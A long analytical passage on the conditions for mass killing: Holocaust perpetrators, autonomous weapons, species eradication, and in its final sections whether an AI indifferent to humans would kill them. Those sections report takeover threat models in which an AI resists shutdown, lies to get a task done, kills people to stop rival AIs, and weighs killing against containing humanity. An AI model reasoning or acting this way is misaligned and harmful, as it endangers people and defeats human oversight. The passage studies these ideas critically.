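The work became easier for the rest as others took over more of the shooting. In later operations the battalion usually worked with "Trawniki men", Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians whom the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. These men drove Jews from their homes and shot those who could not walk, while the German policemen surrounded the ghetto and helped load the trains to Treblinka. The policemen still shot Jews they found hiding in the forests. But twenty years later, many who spoke of Józefów with horror described the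 deportations with detachment, saying they had only stood in the cordon. The Holocaust Chronicle reports that by the end of 1943 the battalion and other police units had shot 38,000 Jews and helped deport 45,000 more to Treblinka.

### Browning and Goldhagen on the same testimony

In *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, Browning (2024) argues that conformity explains most of the killing. The battalion had to shoot even if individuals did not, so anyone who refused left the shooting to his comrades and risked isolation in a hostile country. Most who refused said they were too weak, because claiming to be too good would have insulted the others. That excuse did not challenge the idea that a real man was tough enough to kill.

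In Browning's account, ideology made it easier to conform. Years of propaganda had put Jews outside the community the men felt obligated to, and the war made it easy to count them as part of the enemy. But he found little sign that indoctrination had prepared the men to kill. About 200 issues of the police's ideological circulars survive, and only two pieces in them deal entirely with Jews. Guidelines for fighting partisans called for killing suspects without mercy, but he found no similar instructions for killing unarmed Jewish women and children.

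Goldhagen, who thinks that ordinary Germans shared Hitler's view of Jews, used the same court records to argue that the men killed because they believed it was right. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he cites a policeman who said that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. The men also displayed photographs of their operations and ordered copies. Goldhagen attributes their distress at Józefów to disgust at the blood, like that of soldiers after their first battle, and thinks it doesn't show whether they disapproved.

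He also has a good reply to the argument from conformity. If the men feared looking cowardly but not looking like friends of the Jews, he argues, their group must already have accepted the killing. Browning answers that the men were thinking about themselves, not the victims. One of them said he had wanted to master the situation and that the Jews would die with or without him.

Browning's account doesn't explain the volunteers or the photographs very well. He also admits that the testimony contains almost nothing about antisemitism, because the investigators hardly asked about it and the men had no reason to bring it up.

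Goldhagen's account doesn't easily explain why the battalion also killed people who weren't Jews. In January 1943 some of the men were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, found that all but the oldest inhabitants had fled, and shot 12 to 15 elderly Poles, mostly women. They carried on even after hearing during the shooting that the policeman was only wounded, then burned the village and went to the cinema.

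The battalion also included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One German witness recalled that they took part in every operation. Two of the Luxembourgers later published memoirs that mention their acts of resistance but never mention Jews. Browning infers that they killed like everyone else, since they would surely have boasted about refusing. This is plausible, but it relies on the memoirs' silence and one witness's memory.

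The disagreement also depends on which testimony each historian trusts. Goldhagen rejected any self-excusing statement that he could not corroborate. This protects him from the killers' lies but excludes most possible evidence of reluctance. Browning accepts some of it when it is detailed and damaging to the witness. One man, for example, denied almost everything, then returned uninvited two days later and described deliberately missing his fourth victim, running into the woods and vomiting.

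Browning seems closer to the truth about most of the men at Józefów, and Goldhagen about the minority who volunteered. The battalion is good evidence that recruiting killers takes much less ideology than planning an extermination, but not that it takes none, because these men had lived for nine years under a government that treated Jews as enemies.

### From shooting to gas

The killing harmed the men who did it and worried their commanders. In the autumn of 1941, after Himmler watched a unit shoot 100 Jews, a commander told him to look at the men's eyes. "These men are finished for the rest of their lives," he said, according to Facing History's *Establishing the Killing Centers*. Some of the shooters called the effect *Seelenbelastung*, a burdening of the soul.

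The SS responded partly with gas vans, trucks whose sealed compartments filled with exhaust fumes. August Becker, a chemist who inspected them, later testified that his superior had told him the firing squads could no longer bear the stress. Otto Ohlendorf, the commander who told his judges that Jewish children would have grown up to be dangerous, gave a similar reason at Nuremberg in January 1946. He testified that Himmler did not want his men, most of them married, to have to aim at women and children, according to a transcript on PHDN, a French website that opposes Holocaust denial.

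The gas vans still put a mental strain on the men. According to PHDN, Ohlendorf said that his unit leaders preferred shooting because unloading the bodies was "an unnecessary mental strain". He estimated that the vans had killed perhaps a few hundred people, which is far too low for the vans as a whole. At Chełmno, in occupied Poland, the SS used three of them to murder at least 152,000 Jews and 4,300 Roma, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Chełmno Death Camp*.

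The SS used gas partly to spare the shooters, but also because it wanted secrecy and had experienced staff available, since German doctors had been gassing disabled patients since 1940. Goldhagen calls it a misconception that the Germans needed gas chambers to kill efficiently. The shootings at Babyn Yar and Lublin each killed tens of thousands of people in two days, which supports him. The more important effect of gas was that fewer people had to kill someone face to face.

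The journalist Gitta Sereny counted 96 Germans who moved from the programme for murdering disabled patients to the death camps. Guards from Trawniki outnumbered the German staff at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka by about four to one, which suggests that roughly 500 people ran the three camps, where about 1.7 million people died.

| Killing | People directly involved | Deaths | Deaths per person involved |
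|---|---|---|---|
| Józefów | About 500 policemen | About 1,500 | 3 |
| Chełmno | About 100 SS men and policemen | At least 156,000 | 1,500 |
| Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka | About 500 staff and guards | About 1.7 million | 3,400 |
| Hiroshima | 12 men on the bomber | 70,000 to 140,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 |

The killing took more people than these numbers suggest. Thousands of policemen and railway workers brought the victims to the camps, and the SS forced Jewish prisoners to do most of the work with the bodies. More than 100,000 people helped build the atomic bomb, though most did not know what they were making.

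Launching nuclear missiles takes even fewer people. In the American Minuteman force, two officers in an underground centre control ten missiles, and two such crews can normally launch all 50 in a squadron. The Air Force also tries to keep doubters out of these jobs. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

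### Does needing killers hold leaders back?

A leader who needs thousands of people to kill has to worry that some will refuse, talk or change sides, and has to spend time persuading them. In October 1943, for instance, Himmler told SS generals that seeing a thousand corpses lying together and remaining "decent" had made them hard. Leader Maynard notes that even the most powerful totalitarian regimes could not direct such violence by coercion alone and relied on many people's willing compliance.

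The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest that open refusal is especially dangerous to those in charge. He told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. As *Ordinary Men* recounts, two-thirds continued to the end when they could hear the victim, but when other apparent volunteers refused to go on, 90% of the real ones stopped too. The Nazis seem to have understood this. Policemen could usually decline to shoot, but the authorities court-martialled men who urged others to refuse, as Browning pointed out in the 1996 debate.

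A leak did slow one Nazi killing programme. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the murder of disabled patients, which many Germans already knew about. Hitler suspended the central gassing programme that month. But doctors went on killing patients with drugs and by starvation, and some of the staff who had run the gas chambers moved to the death camps.

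Refusal by individuals has rarely stopped a mass killing, because leaders can usually replace those who refuse. In Rwanda, the government dismissed the prefect who was preventing massacres in Butare. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army replaced him and sent his troops in, and he went to prison. Browning concluded that Trapp's offer "did not matter", since the battalion still killed everyone it had orders to kill. Conformity was enough in that battalion. Where it isn't, a government can add threats, as Guatemala's army did with its civil patrols.

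The need for soldiers willing to kill probably prevents more massacres than the historical record shows. If a ruler never gives the order because he expects his army to refuse, no dataset records the decision. Soldiers abandoned their rulers in Iran in 1979 and in Egypt in 2011, so the fear of refusal is reasonable. The need for willing soldiers probably protects a ruler's own people more than it protects foreigners or a minority whom his soldiers already regard as enemies.

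### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that a dictator could use them against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it added that police use of such weapons could threaten peaceful protest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

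Defenders of the technology expect fewer atrocities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot would not panic, seek revenge or shoot early to save itself, and that it could report soldiers who broke the law. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

The two sides mostly worry about different atrocities. Browning distinguishes massacres by angry or frightened soldiers, such as My Lai in Vietnam, from "atrocity by policy", which a government plans. Arkin's robots might well prevent some massacres of the first kind, but they would make the second kind, which caused most of the deaths in this history, easier to carry out. A government that wanted civilians dead could change the robots' instructions, and no robot would step forward as some men did at Józefów.

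Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. Their expert group had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, ahead of a review conference that November. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a General Assembly committee resolution urging the group to finish its work. Five voted against it, including the United States and Russia.

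### AI that chooses targets

Armies already use AI to find targets, usually with a person approving each attack. In February 2024 an American official said that image-recognition software had helped identify targets for more than 85 US air strikes in Iraq and Syria. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone on its own.

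The most disputed case is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

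If the officers' account is right, keeping a person in the process does not guarantee much deliberation. In one version of Milgram's experiment, volunteers did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks, and nearly all of them continued to the end. Approving names that a computer has suggested feels more like that supporting task than like walking a victim into a forest. But the public knows about Lavender because people who used it talked to a journalist, and a fully automatic system would have fewer people who could do that.

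### Replacing the people rulers depend on

Recent writing on AI extends this concern from soldiers to everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could do their work and be loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose the influence that comes from being needed even without a coup. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that incentive would weaken as machines took over those roles.

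Both works apply to mass killing, though neither is mainly about it. A ruler with a loyal automated army would not need propaganda to recruit killers, or the conformity that contributed so much to the shooting at Józefów. An AI acting for itself would not even need a ruler to give the order. This is still a forecast, because today's armies depend on people to supply, repair and command their machines.

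The forecast also assumes that the machines will obey. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than a battalion in which at least 80% of the men went along. But a government that controlled the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas Trapp's officers had to deal with each reluctant man separately.

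## Wolves, thylacines and screwworms: eradicating species seen as threats

Wolves are not human, so people can kill them without first dehumanizing them. Campaigns to eradicate animals therefore help to show what else people need, besides a lack of moral concern, before they try to eliminate a threat completely. A lack of concern is not enough, because most people give little weight to the life of a rat or a mosquito, yet governments have tried to eradicate very few species.

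### Tasmania's bounty on the thylacine

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a shy, striped marsupial predator the size of a large dog. The National Museum of Australia estimates in *Extinction of thylacine* that about 5,000 lived in Tasmania when Europeans settled there in the early 1800s. The Van Diemen's Land Company, which farmed sheep, offered bounties for them in 1830 and 1839. In 1888 the Tasmanian government began paying £1 for each dead adult and 10 shillings for each juvenile. Robert Paddle, a psychologist who wrote a history of the extinction, counts 2,207 claimed killings by the time the scheme ended in 1909. The rewards cost the government at most about £2,200 over 21 years.

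Paddle argues that farmers made the thylacine a scapegoat. Wool prices fell in the 1880s and farms failed, and rural politicians pushed the bounty through parliament against all the available statistics on sheep farming. In his view, the real problems were packs of feral dogs, unsuitable land and incompetent managers. Nic Haygarth's *Theophilus Jones and the thylacine* adds that shepherds could blame a "tiger" for their own poor work, and that the name made their job sound more dangerous. John Lyne, the wool-grower who led the campaign for the bounty, called the animal a "dingo", after the wild dog that killed sheep on the Australian mainland.

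Recent anatomical work supports Paddle. Weisbecker, Pask and colleagues (2026), in *Skull morphology of the extinct Tasmanian tiger suggests unique biting style*, conclude that the thylacine weighed about 17 kg and had a skull suited to fast, snapping bites at small, agile prey. They estimate that its prey weighed about 45% as much as it did, or less than 8 kg. Most adult sheep would have been too heavy, but lambs would not, so thylacines probably killed some livestock, though far less than farmers claimed.

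The bounty did not reflect the size of the threat either. The government kept it in force although scientists and others knew that thylacines were becoming scarce, according to the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon*, and a 1928 law listed the species as "wholly unprotected". Parliamentary opponents of protection gave way only on 10 July 1936. The last known thylacine died 59 days later in Hobart's zoo, where she had no access to her den on freezing nights and hot days. Habitat loss, competition from dogs and diseases such as mange had reduced the population along with hunting.

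The National Museum describes settlers as hating and fearing the thylacine, but other people kept thylacines as pets. Paddle also blames scientists who believed that marsupials were inferior and would die out whatever anyone did. This belief helps explain why so few people tried to save the thylacine, but farmers who thought it was ruining them had a reason to want it dead even if they didn't share the belief.

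### The war on wolves

Wolves did more damage. A bounty on them was among the first laws of the Massachusetts Bay Colony, and colonists in Ipswich nailed wolves' heads to the door of their meeting house. But the danger was mostly to property. Historic Ipswich's *Killing Wolves* (2021) quotes the seventeenth-century traveller John Josselyn, who wrote that nobody had ever known a wolf to attack a person, though wolves often killed pigs, goats and calves.

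In *Vicious* (2004), the historian Jon Coleman asks why Americans were so cruel to wolves they could simply have killed. Lehman's review of the book, *How the Wolf Became Bad* (2006), retells its opening story. In 1814 the naturalist John James Audubon watched an Ohio farmer climb into a pit where he had trapped three wolves, which cowered. The farmer cut their hamstrings, hauled them out one at a time and set his dogs on them before shooting them. He said he was "paying them off in full" for the livestock they had killed.

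This farmer was punishing the wolves, which suggests he blamed them, as people seldom do with vermin. Coleman traces the attitude partly to the Bible, whose shepherds and flocks led colonists to see wolves as greedy thieves. Settlers also told stories about wolves surrounding lone travellers at night. In winter, communities formed a ring around a forest, walked inwards killing every wild animal they met, and then held a feast paid for with the bounties. Coleman thinks such hunts restored a sense of control to people who often felt powerless on the frontier. If he is right, the hatred came from attributing human vices to an animal, which is almost the opposite of dehumanization.

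Hatred explains people's cruelty to wolves better than it explains the extermination, because livestock owners had a financial reason to kill wolves whatever they felt. In the West, ranchers and hunters poisoned carcasses with strychnine. Montana paid about $340,000 in bounties on about 80,000 wolves between 1883 and 1918. Bounties become less effective as a species gets rarer, because a hunter can search for weeks without earning anything. From 1915 the federal government employed salaried hunters, who could afford to pursue the last few wolves in a district. By 1960 only a few hundred wolves survived in the 48 contiguous states, nearly all in northern Minnesota.

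These federal hunters seem to have felt much less hatred than the farmers. In an interview with Guterman in *Americans' Brutal Near-Extermination of the Wolf*, Coleman says they told stories about "last wolves" that portrayed the animals almost as romantic outlaws and mourned their loss, though the hunters killed them anyway. The Christian Century quotes Coleman's explanation that Americans had embedded their hatred "in stories, rituals and institutions built to withstand historical change". This resembles Leader Maynard's point that an ideology can govern people who don't believe in it. But ranchers still wanted the wolves gone for economic reasons, so the agency might have had the same job even without frightening stories about wolves.

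Americans changed their minds about wolves once most of them lived in cities and no longer lost calves and sheep to them. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and in 1995 and 1996 the government released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Chad McKittrick went to jail for shooting one of them near Red Lodge, Montana, in April 1995. Ranchers still resent the wolves, but they are no longer the only people with a say. The government could restore wolves only because they had survived in Canada. Tasmania changed its mind in 1936, too late to save the thylacine, which lived nowhere else.

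### How sterile flies removed the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including people. The larvae burrow into living flesh, and the resulting infections can kill the host. Governments eliminated it from North and Central America by breeding flies in factories, sterilizing them with radiation and dropping them from aircraft. A wild female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she has no offspring.

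Releasing sterile males becomes more effective as the target species gets rarer, whereas hunting becomes harder. A simplified calculation shows how the method can eliminate a population. Suppose an area has one million wild males and one million wild females, and that the population would grow fivefold in each generation if left alone. Aircraft release nine million sterile males per generation, and these compete equally well for mates. Only one female in ten then mates with a fertile male, so the next generation has 500,000 females (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 5). After the next release, only one female in 19 mates with a fertile male, and the number of females falls to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, and then none.

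By the same calculation, if the programme releases three million sterile males instead of nine million, a quarter of the females mate with fertile males and the population still grows, to 1.25 million. In this example, the programme has to release more than four sterile males for every wild one to shrink the population.

The United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966, though flies kept arriving from Mexico. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, a CNN article from September 2026, reports 473 confirmed American cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 in 1972. The United States and its neighbours therefore pushed the fly south, at times releasing 500 million sterile flies a week. By the early 2000s they had driven it out of Central America, and they kept it out with continual releases in the Darién, the rainforest between Panama and Colombia. This barrier cost about $15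 million a year around 2020, a small fraction of what the fly had cost ranchers.

Eradicating the screwworm did not require anyone to hate it. Ranchers surely loathed it, but the method involved no contact with the wild flies and gave no one an opportunity for cruelty.

### The return of the screwworm

In 2023 the fly broke through the barrier, and Panama's cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. The first American case came on 3 June 2026. By October 2026, Mexico and the Central American countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to the CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*.

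The US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said at the beginning of September that there had been only 48 American cases and that the predictions of disaster had been wrong. By 4 December there were 218, with 163 in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona (Texas Business Brief, *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas*, 2026). Texas had 37 cases in the latest week, up from 13 two weeks earlier. As of late October, no person had caught the parasite in the United States.

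The response has been slow mainly because the old sterile-fly factories closed long ago. Rollins estimated that the campaign needed 400 to 500 million sterile flies a week, but the hemisphere's only plant was producing 100 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico in June, but *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported at the end of November that a shortage of flies was still hampering the work. Dave Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the eradication programme, told CNN he blamed "overconfidence with the success of the program".

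### Should anyone finish the job?

The barrier's failure strengthened the case for eliminating the screwworm everywhere, including most of South America, where it still lives. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), a group of 19 ethicists, biologists and social scientists, considered this in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, published in *Science* in May. They argue that it is sometimes acceptable to deliberately make a species extinct, "but only extremely rarely".

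Genetic engineering could make the extinction of the screwworm affordable. Scientists have bred a strain whose female larvae die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline, so a factory can withhold it and raise only males. These males are cheaper to produce, need less radiation and are more likely to mate. Scientists could also attach the trait to a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit instead of the usual half. The trait would then spread through the wild population on its own.

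Most of the group found the argument for eliminating the screwworm compelling. The fly causes great suffering, its disappearance from North America did no known ecological harm, and its return suggested that only complete eradication would last. Against eradication, they considered that a species may have value simply as a species, and that the fly may do some good, for instance by limiting deer numbers. One member, the entomologist Maxwell Scott, has helped develop the modified strains, but most of the others study ethics or conservation and had no obvious stake in using them.

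Kaebnick and colleagues were more hesitant about eradicating the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa, although malaria kills more than half a million people a year and they thought the argument for extinction was arguably even stronger. They reasoned that eliminating the malaria parasite would be enough, and that bed nets, vaccines and health care could help to do it. They also rejected even a small but real risk of wiping out rats and mice worldwide to save island birds. Their reasoning about mosquitoes is a last-resort argument like the one Valentino attributes to leaders who commit mass killing, except that Kaebnick and colleagues looked for alternatives and changed their conclusion when they found one.

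They also worried that people, themselves included, accept the extinction of a fly more easily because they find parasites disgusting or rank insects below other animals. They argued that people living near a species should usually have the most say, but that its complete extinction concerns everyone.

### Eradicate or manage

In these cases, people chose to eliminate an animal when doing so was cheap and living with it would have meant continuing expense. Keeping wolves away with shepherds and dogs costs a rancher money every year, while killing a wolf costs a single bounty. Elimination also required that nobody influential wanted the animal alive. The thylacine's few defenders could not overcome the sheep farmers, and the screwworm has hardly any defenders even now.

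Campaigns that reached or nearly reached elimination are a biased sample, however. Most harmful species survive because eradication is too difficult. American hunters shot and poisoned coyotes much as they did wolves, but coyotes became more widespread than ever. From 1957 the US government sprayed millions of acres of the South with insecticide to destroy imported fire ants. The poison also killed wildlife, the ants spread, and the government gave up in the 1970s. In 1969 the World Health Organization abandoned its campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide. Farmers and governments now mostly try to keep such species at a tolerable level, usually because they failed to do more rather than out of respect for the species.

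A threat that nobody can negotiate with therefore doesn't automatically lead to extermination. The outcome depends on how much extermination and management cost and what happens if extermination fails. A partial success may also need permanent maintenance, as the Darién barrier did.

These conditions apply only loosely to human victims. Animals can't bargain or promise to stop, so people deciding what to do about wolves have fewer options than a government facing rebels or an AI facing humans, which makes elimination more attractive. Elimination is also safer against animals, because the survivors can't plan revenge, find allies or persuade the killers' own side to refuse. A failed campaign against fire ants wasted money and killed wildlife, but it didn't give the ants a reason to fight harder, as massacres often give people.

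Another difference is that the men who killed Tutsi and Jewish infants needed an elaborate theory to justify it, whereas Tasmania paid for dead juvenile thylacines without one, because a young predator normally grows up to be a predator.

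## Whether an AI indifferent to humans would fit either explanation

Tasmanian farmers and politicians wiped out the thylacine because they thought it harmful and gave its life no weight. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a powerful enough AI to treat people in much the same way. Their hypothetical system has goals unrelated to humans, such as proving theorems or making paperclips, and places no positive or negative value on human lives. If such an AI killed people to protect itself, it would be a purer case of security logic than any human government.

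### Why it might kill people

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal-directed system would benefit from acquiring resources, protecting itself and keeping its goals unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct.

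An AI could harm people without any ill will. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, compares such an AI to a chess program, which plans towards checkmate without desiring it the way a person would. An AI assistant asked to find a great television at a great price might lie to the seller simply because lying is a good move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI risk researcher, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it could use for other things.

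In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gives two main reasons why a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone. First, it could take the energy stored in living things as well as the energy of the Sun, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. Second, people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all closely enough to catch every secret project. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

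If people died because the AI used up what they needed to live, their deaths would be a by-product, like deaths from the fallout that SIOP-62 would have spread over Finland. That would hardly be mass killing in the sense used here, because the AI would not be targeting anyone. The preventive argument does describe mass killing. It closely resembles what Moses calls permanent security, because the AI would kill people for what they might do years from now, and most of them would have done nothing.

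### What such an AI would need, lack or replace

Like human perpetrators, an indifferent AI would need to believe that people threaten it, but its belief might be true. Jews posed no threat to the Nazi leadership, whereas people can cut the power to a data centre or build a rival AI. If the AI based its belief on evidence, it should stop seeing people as a threat once they no longer have advanced computer chips or any way to make them.

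Human killers usually needed a theory about blood or descent before they could treat a whole people, infants included, as one enemy. The AI would have less reason to treat everyone as one enemy, since most people alive couldn't help build a superintelligence. But telling the dangerous from the harmless takes effort, and an agent that gives lives no weight has no reason to make it. The RAF burned whole cities partly because its crews could not reliably hit a factory at night, and nobody had to believe that German babies were dangerous. Similarly, an AI might kill everyone because that was simpler. It could also reason, as Ohlendorf claimed to, that children grow up to be a threat. The Nazis applied that reasoning to one invented race, but an AI could apply it to all humans without inventing anything, because any human population with books and enough time might build computers again.

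An AI without a conscience would not need to justify the killing to itself, whereas Stangl said that humiliating the prisoners made it possible for his men to do their work. The AI might still need to justify its actions to others. If it depended on human helpers, it could encourage them to hate or fear one another, and the old ideological causes of mass killing would then be present again among those helpers.

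An AI with armed robots would not have to recruit killers. But it would need people to run the power stations and chip factories until it had enough machines to do that work too. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, and they would have a chance to refuse to work.

Cruelty would be useful to an indifferent AI only against people who could still give in. It might terrorize a city to make a government surrender, as Guatemala's army terrorized villages, but it would gain nothing by tormenting prisoners it was about to kill. Doing so would be evidence that it wasn't indifferent.

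An indifferent AI that killed people to keep itself safe would fit the ambitious strategic account almost by definition, because it would see people only in terms of what they can do. It would fit the ideological account only if we counted every set of beliefs about danger as an ideology. Yet Leader Maynard's main objection to the strategic account, that circumstances don't dictate mass killing, still applies. An AI could also disarm people or watch them, so whether it killed them would depend on the drawbacks of each option.

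### When killing would cost less than containment

Suppose the AI measures everything as a share of all the resources it expects to control. If it contains people, there is some chance that they later escape or build a rival, and this would cost it some share of those resources. If it kills them, it pays an extra cost over and above what containment would have cost. That extra cost includes the risk of losing the fight and the loss of anything useful people would have done. Killing is the better option for the AI only if

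chance of serious harm × share lost > extra cost of killing.

The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works. They are based on the assumption that the AI would lose half of everything if a human revolt succeeded.

| The AI's position | Chance that contained humans do serious harm | Expected loss from containing them | Extra cost of killing them | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
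| About as strong as humanity | 10% | 5% | 30% | Containment |
| Clearly stronger | 4% | 2% | 1% | Killing |
| Vastly stronger | 1 in a billion | 0.5 billionths | 0.1 billionths | Killing |
| Vastly stronger, with better surveillance | 1 in 100 billion | 0.005 billionths | 0.1 billionths | Containment |

As the AI grows stronger, killing people takes less effort, but people also become less of a threat to it. Whether greater power strengthens the security case for killing them therefore depends on whether the effort or the threat falls faster.

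Killing everyone could also take fewer resources than containing them. Surveillance has to continue for as long as there are people, as the releases of sterile flies in Panama had to, whereas killing everyone uses resources only once. One commenter on Soares's post points out that several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with the food and energy that person uses. But a truly indifferent AI would save even that small amount if it could, so easy containment isn't enough to protect us.

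Containment that takes few resources does help if the AI cares slightly about humans. Suppose it would give up one billionth of its resources to keep humanity alive. In the second row of the table, where the AI is still fighting, killing is better by 1%, so it would kill anyway. In the third row, where it has already won, killing is better by only 0.4 billionths, so it would let people live. A slight dislike of humans could tip the balance toward killing.

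Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training methods behind today's chatbots, made a similar argument in a comment on Soares's post. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on things like preserving nature and honouring gods they don't believe in. He therefore thinks the important question is whether the AI would care about us even slightly.

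Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and he thinks the most likely reason is war. AIs fighting one another might seize whatever people need to live, because a few days' advantage could decide the outcome. A weak AI might also kill people during its takeover because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't threaten it. These are the conditions in the second row of the table. He thinks it is possible but less likely that an AI would kill everyone for resources out of pure indifference.

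Soares replied that he doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also said he had meant only to show what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that whether AIs will be indifferent is a separate question. Another commenter estimated that a takeover by a misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, but later called both outcomes notably less likely than that. These are all personal guesses that nobody has data to test.

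### Bargaining with an AI

The cost comparison leaves out any deal the people might offer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein notes that most conflicts never become wars, because wars destroy things both sides want. Suppose an AI and humanity each have an even chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from the war, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. This holds even if neither side cares about the other.

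Goldstein nevertheless thinks that war between people and AIs of roughly human ability would be fairly likely, for three reasons. First, AI abilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Second, AIs may grow stronger quickly, so a deal that is fair today won't look fair to the AI next year, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack while they can. This is a commitment problem like the one the Qianlong emperor thought he had with the Dzungars, except that here the side whose promises look unreliable is the one growing stronger. Third, countries at war often limit the fighting by copying each other's restraint, for instance by sparing cities, but an AI might have no cities or civilians for the other side to spare.

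Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and land or political representation for AIs. None of this would help against a vastly stronger AI. Goldstein says that models like his don't apply to people stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

### Does the rarity of extermination count against the argument?

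Critics also object that human history makes instrumental convergence look like a poor predictor of extermination. States have feared their rivals for thousands of years, and many have been ruthless. If wanting security were enough to make a powerful agent exterminate possible enemies, there should be many exterminations. But 91 of Harff's 126 upheavals did not lead to genocide or politicide, and most of the mass killings that did occur left most of the targeted group alive. The destruction of the Dzungars is the best candidate for an extermination driven by security, and even there the Qing kept many of the women and children as bondservants.

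A defender of the preventive argument can reply that several things restrain people from mass killing but would not restrain an indifferent AI. Most people care at least a little about strangers. Leaders need other people to do the killing. Victims are often more useful alive, as workers, taxpayers or recruits. Backe, for example, changed his mind about feeding Soviet people once Germany needed their labour. And few rulers have had the means to exterminate a large people.

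The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI that fears a rival. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, and some Americans argued for attacking first. In 1950 a policy paper for President Truman, NSC-68, rejected the idea partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing alone probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender. Only the practical objection would apply to an AI indifferent to humans, and only if the AI were too weak to win.

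Bayes' rule shows how much the rarity of extermination among humans should change someone's confidence in the claim that a powerful agent indifferent to people would usually exterminate them. The rule compares how probable that rarity would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose someone starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely. If it is false, we would expect extermination to be rare among humans, so we can assign that rarity a probability of 95%. If it is true, the probability depends on how much people resemble the indifferent agent.

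| If the claim is true, how likely is it that human exterminations would still be rare? | Belief in the claim after seeing that they are rare |
|---|---|
| 5% (people are much like the indifferent agent) | 5% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% (sympathy, the need for helpers and the usefulness of victims explain the restraint) | 46% |

The historical cases support a figure near the bottom of the table, because restraint often came from things an indifferent AI would lack, such as the fear that soldiers would refuse. Campaigns against animals are a better comparison, because people feel little for pests and don't need their cooperation. Governments have eradicated few species, mostly because they couldn't eradicate more. Rarity should therefore lower confidence in the claim only somewhat, perhaps from 50% to 40%.

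Human beings are powerful agents, and they usually don't exterminate whoever might threaten them. This refutes the broader claim that any powerful agent seeking security will do so. Defenders of the preventive argument therefore have to rely heavily on the AI's indifference, the assumption their critics find easiest to doubt.

### Doubts about instrumental convergence

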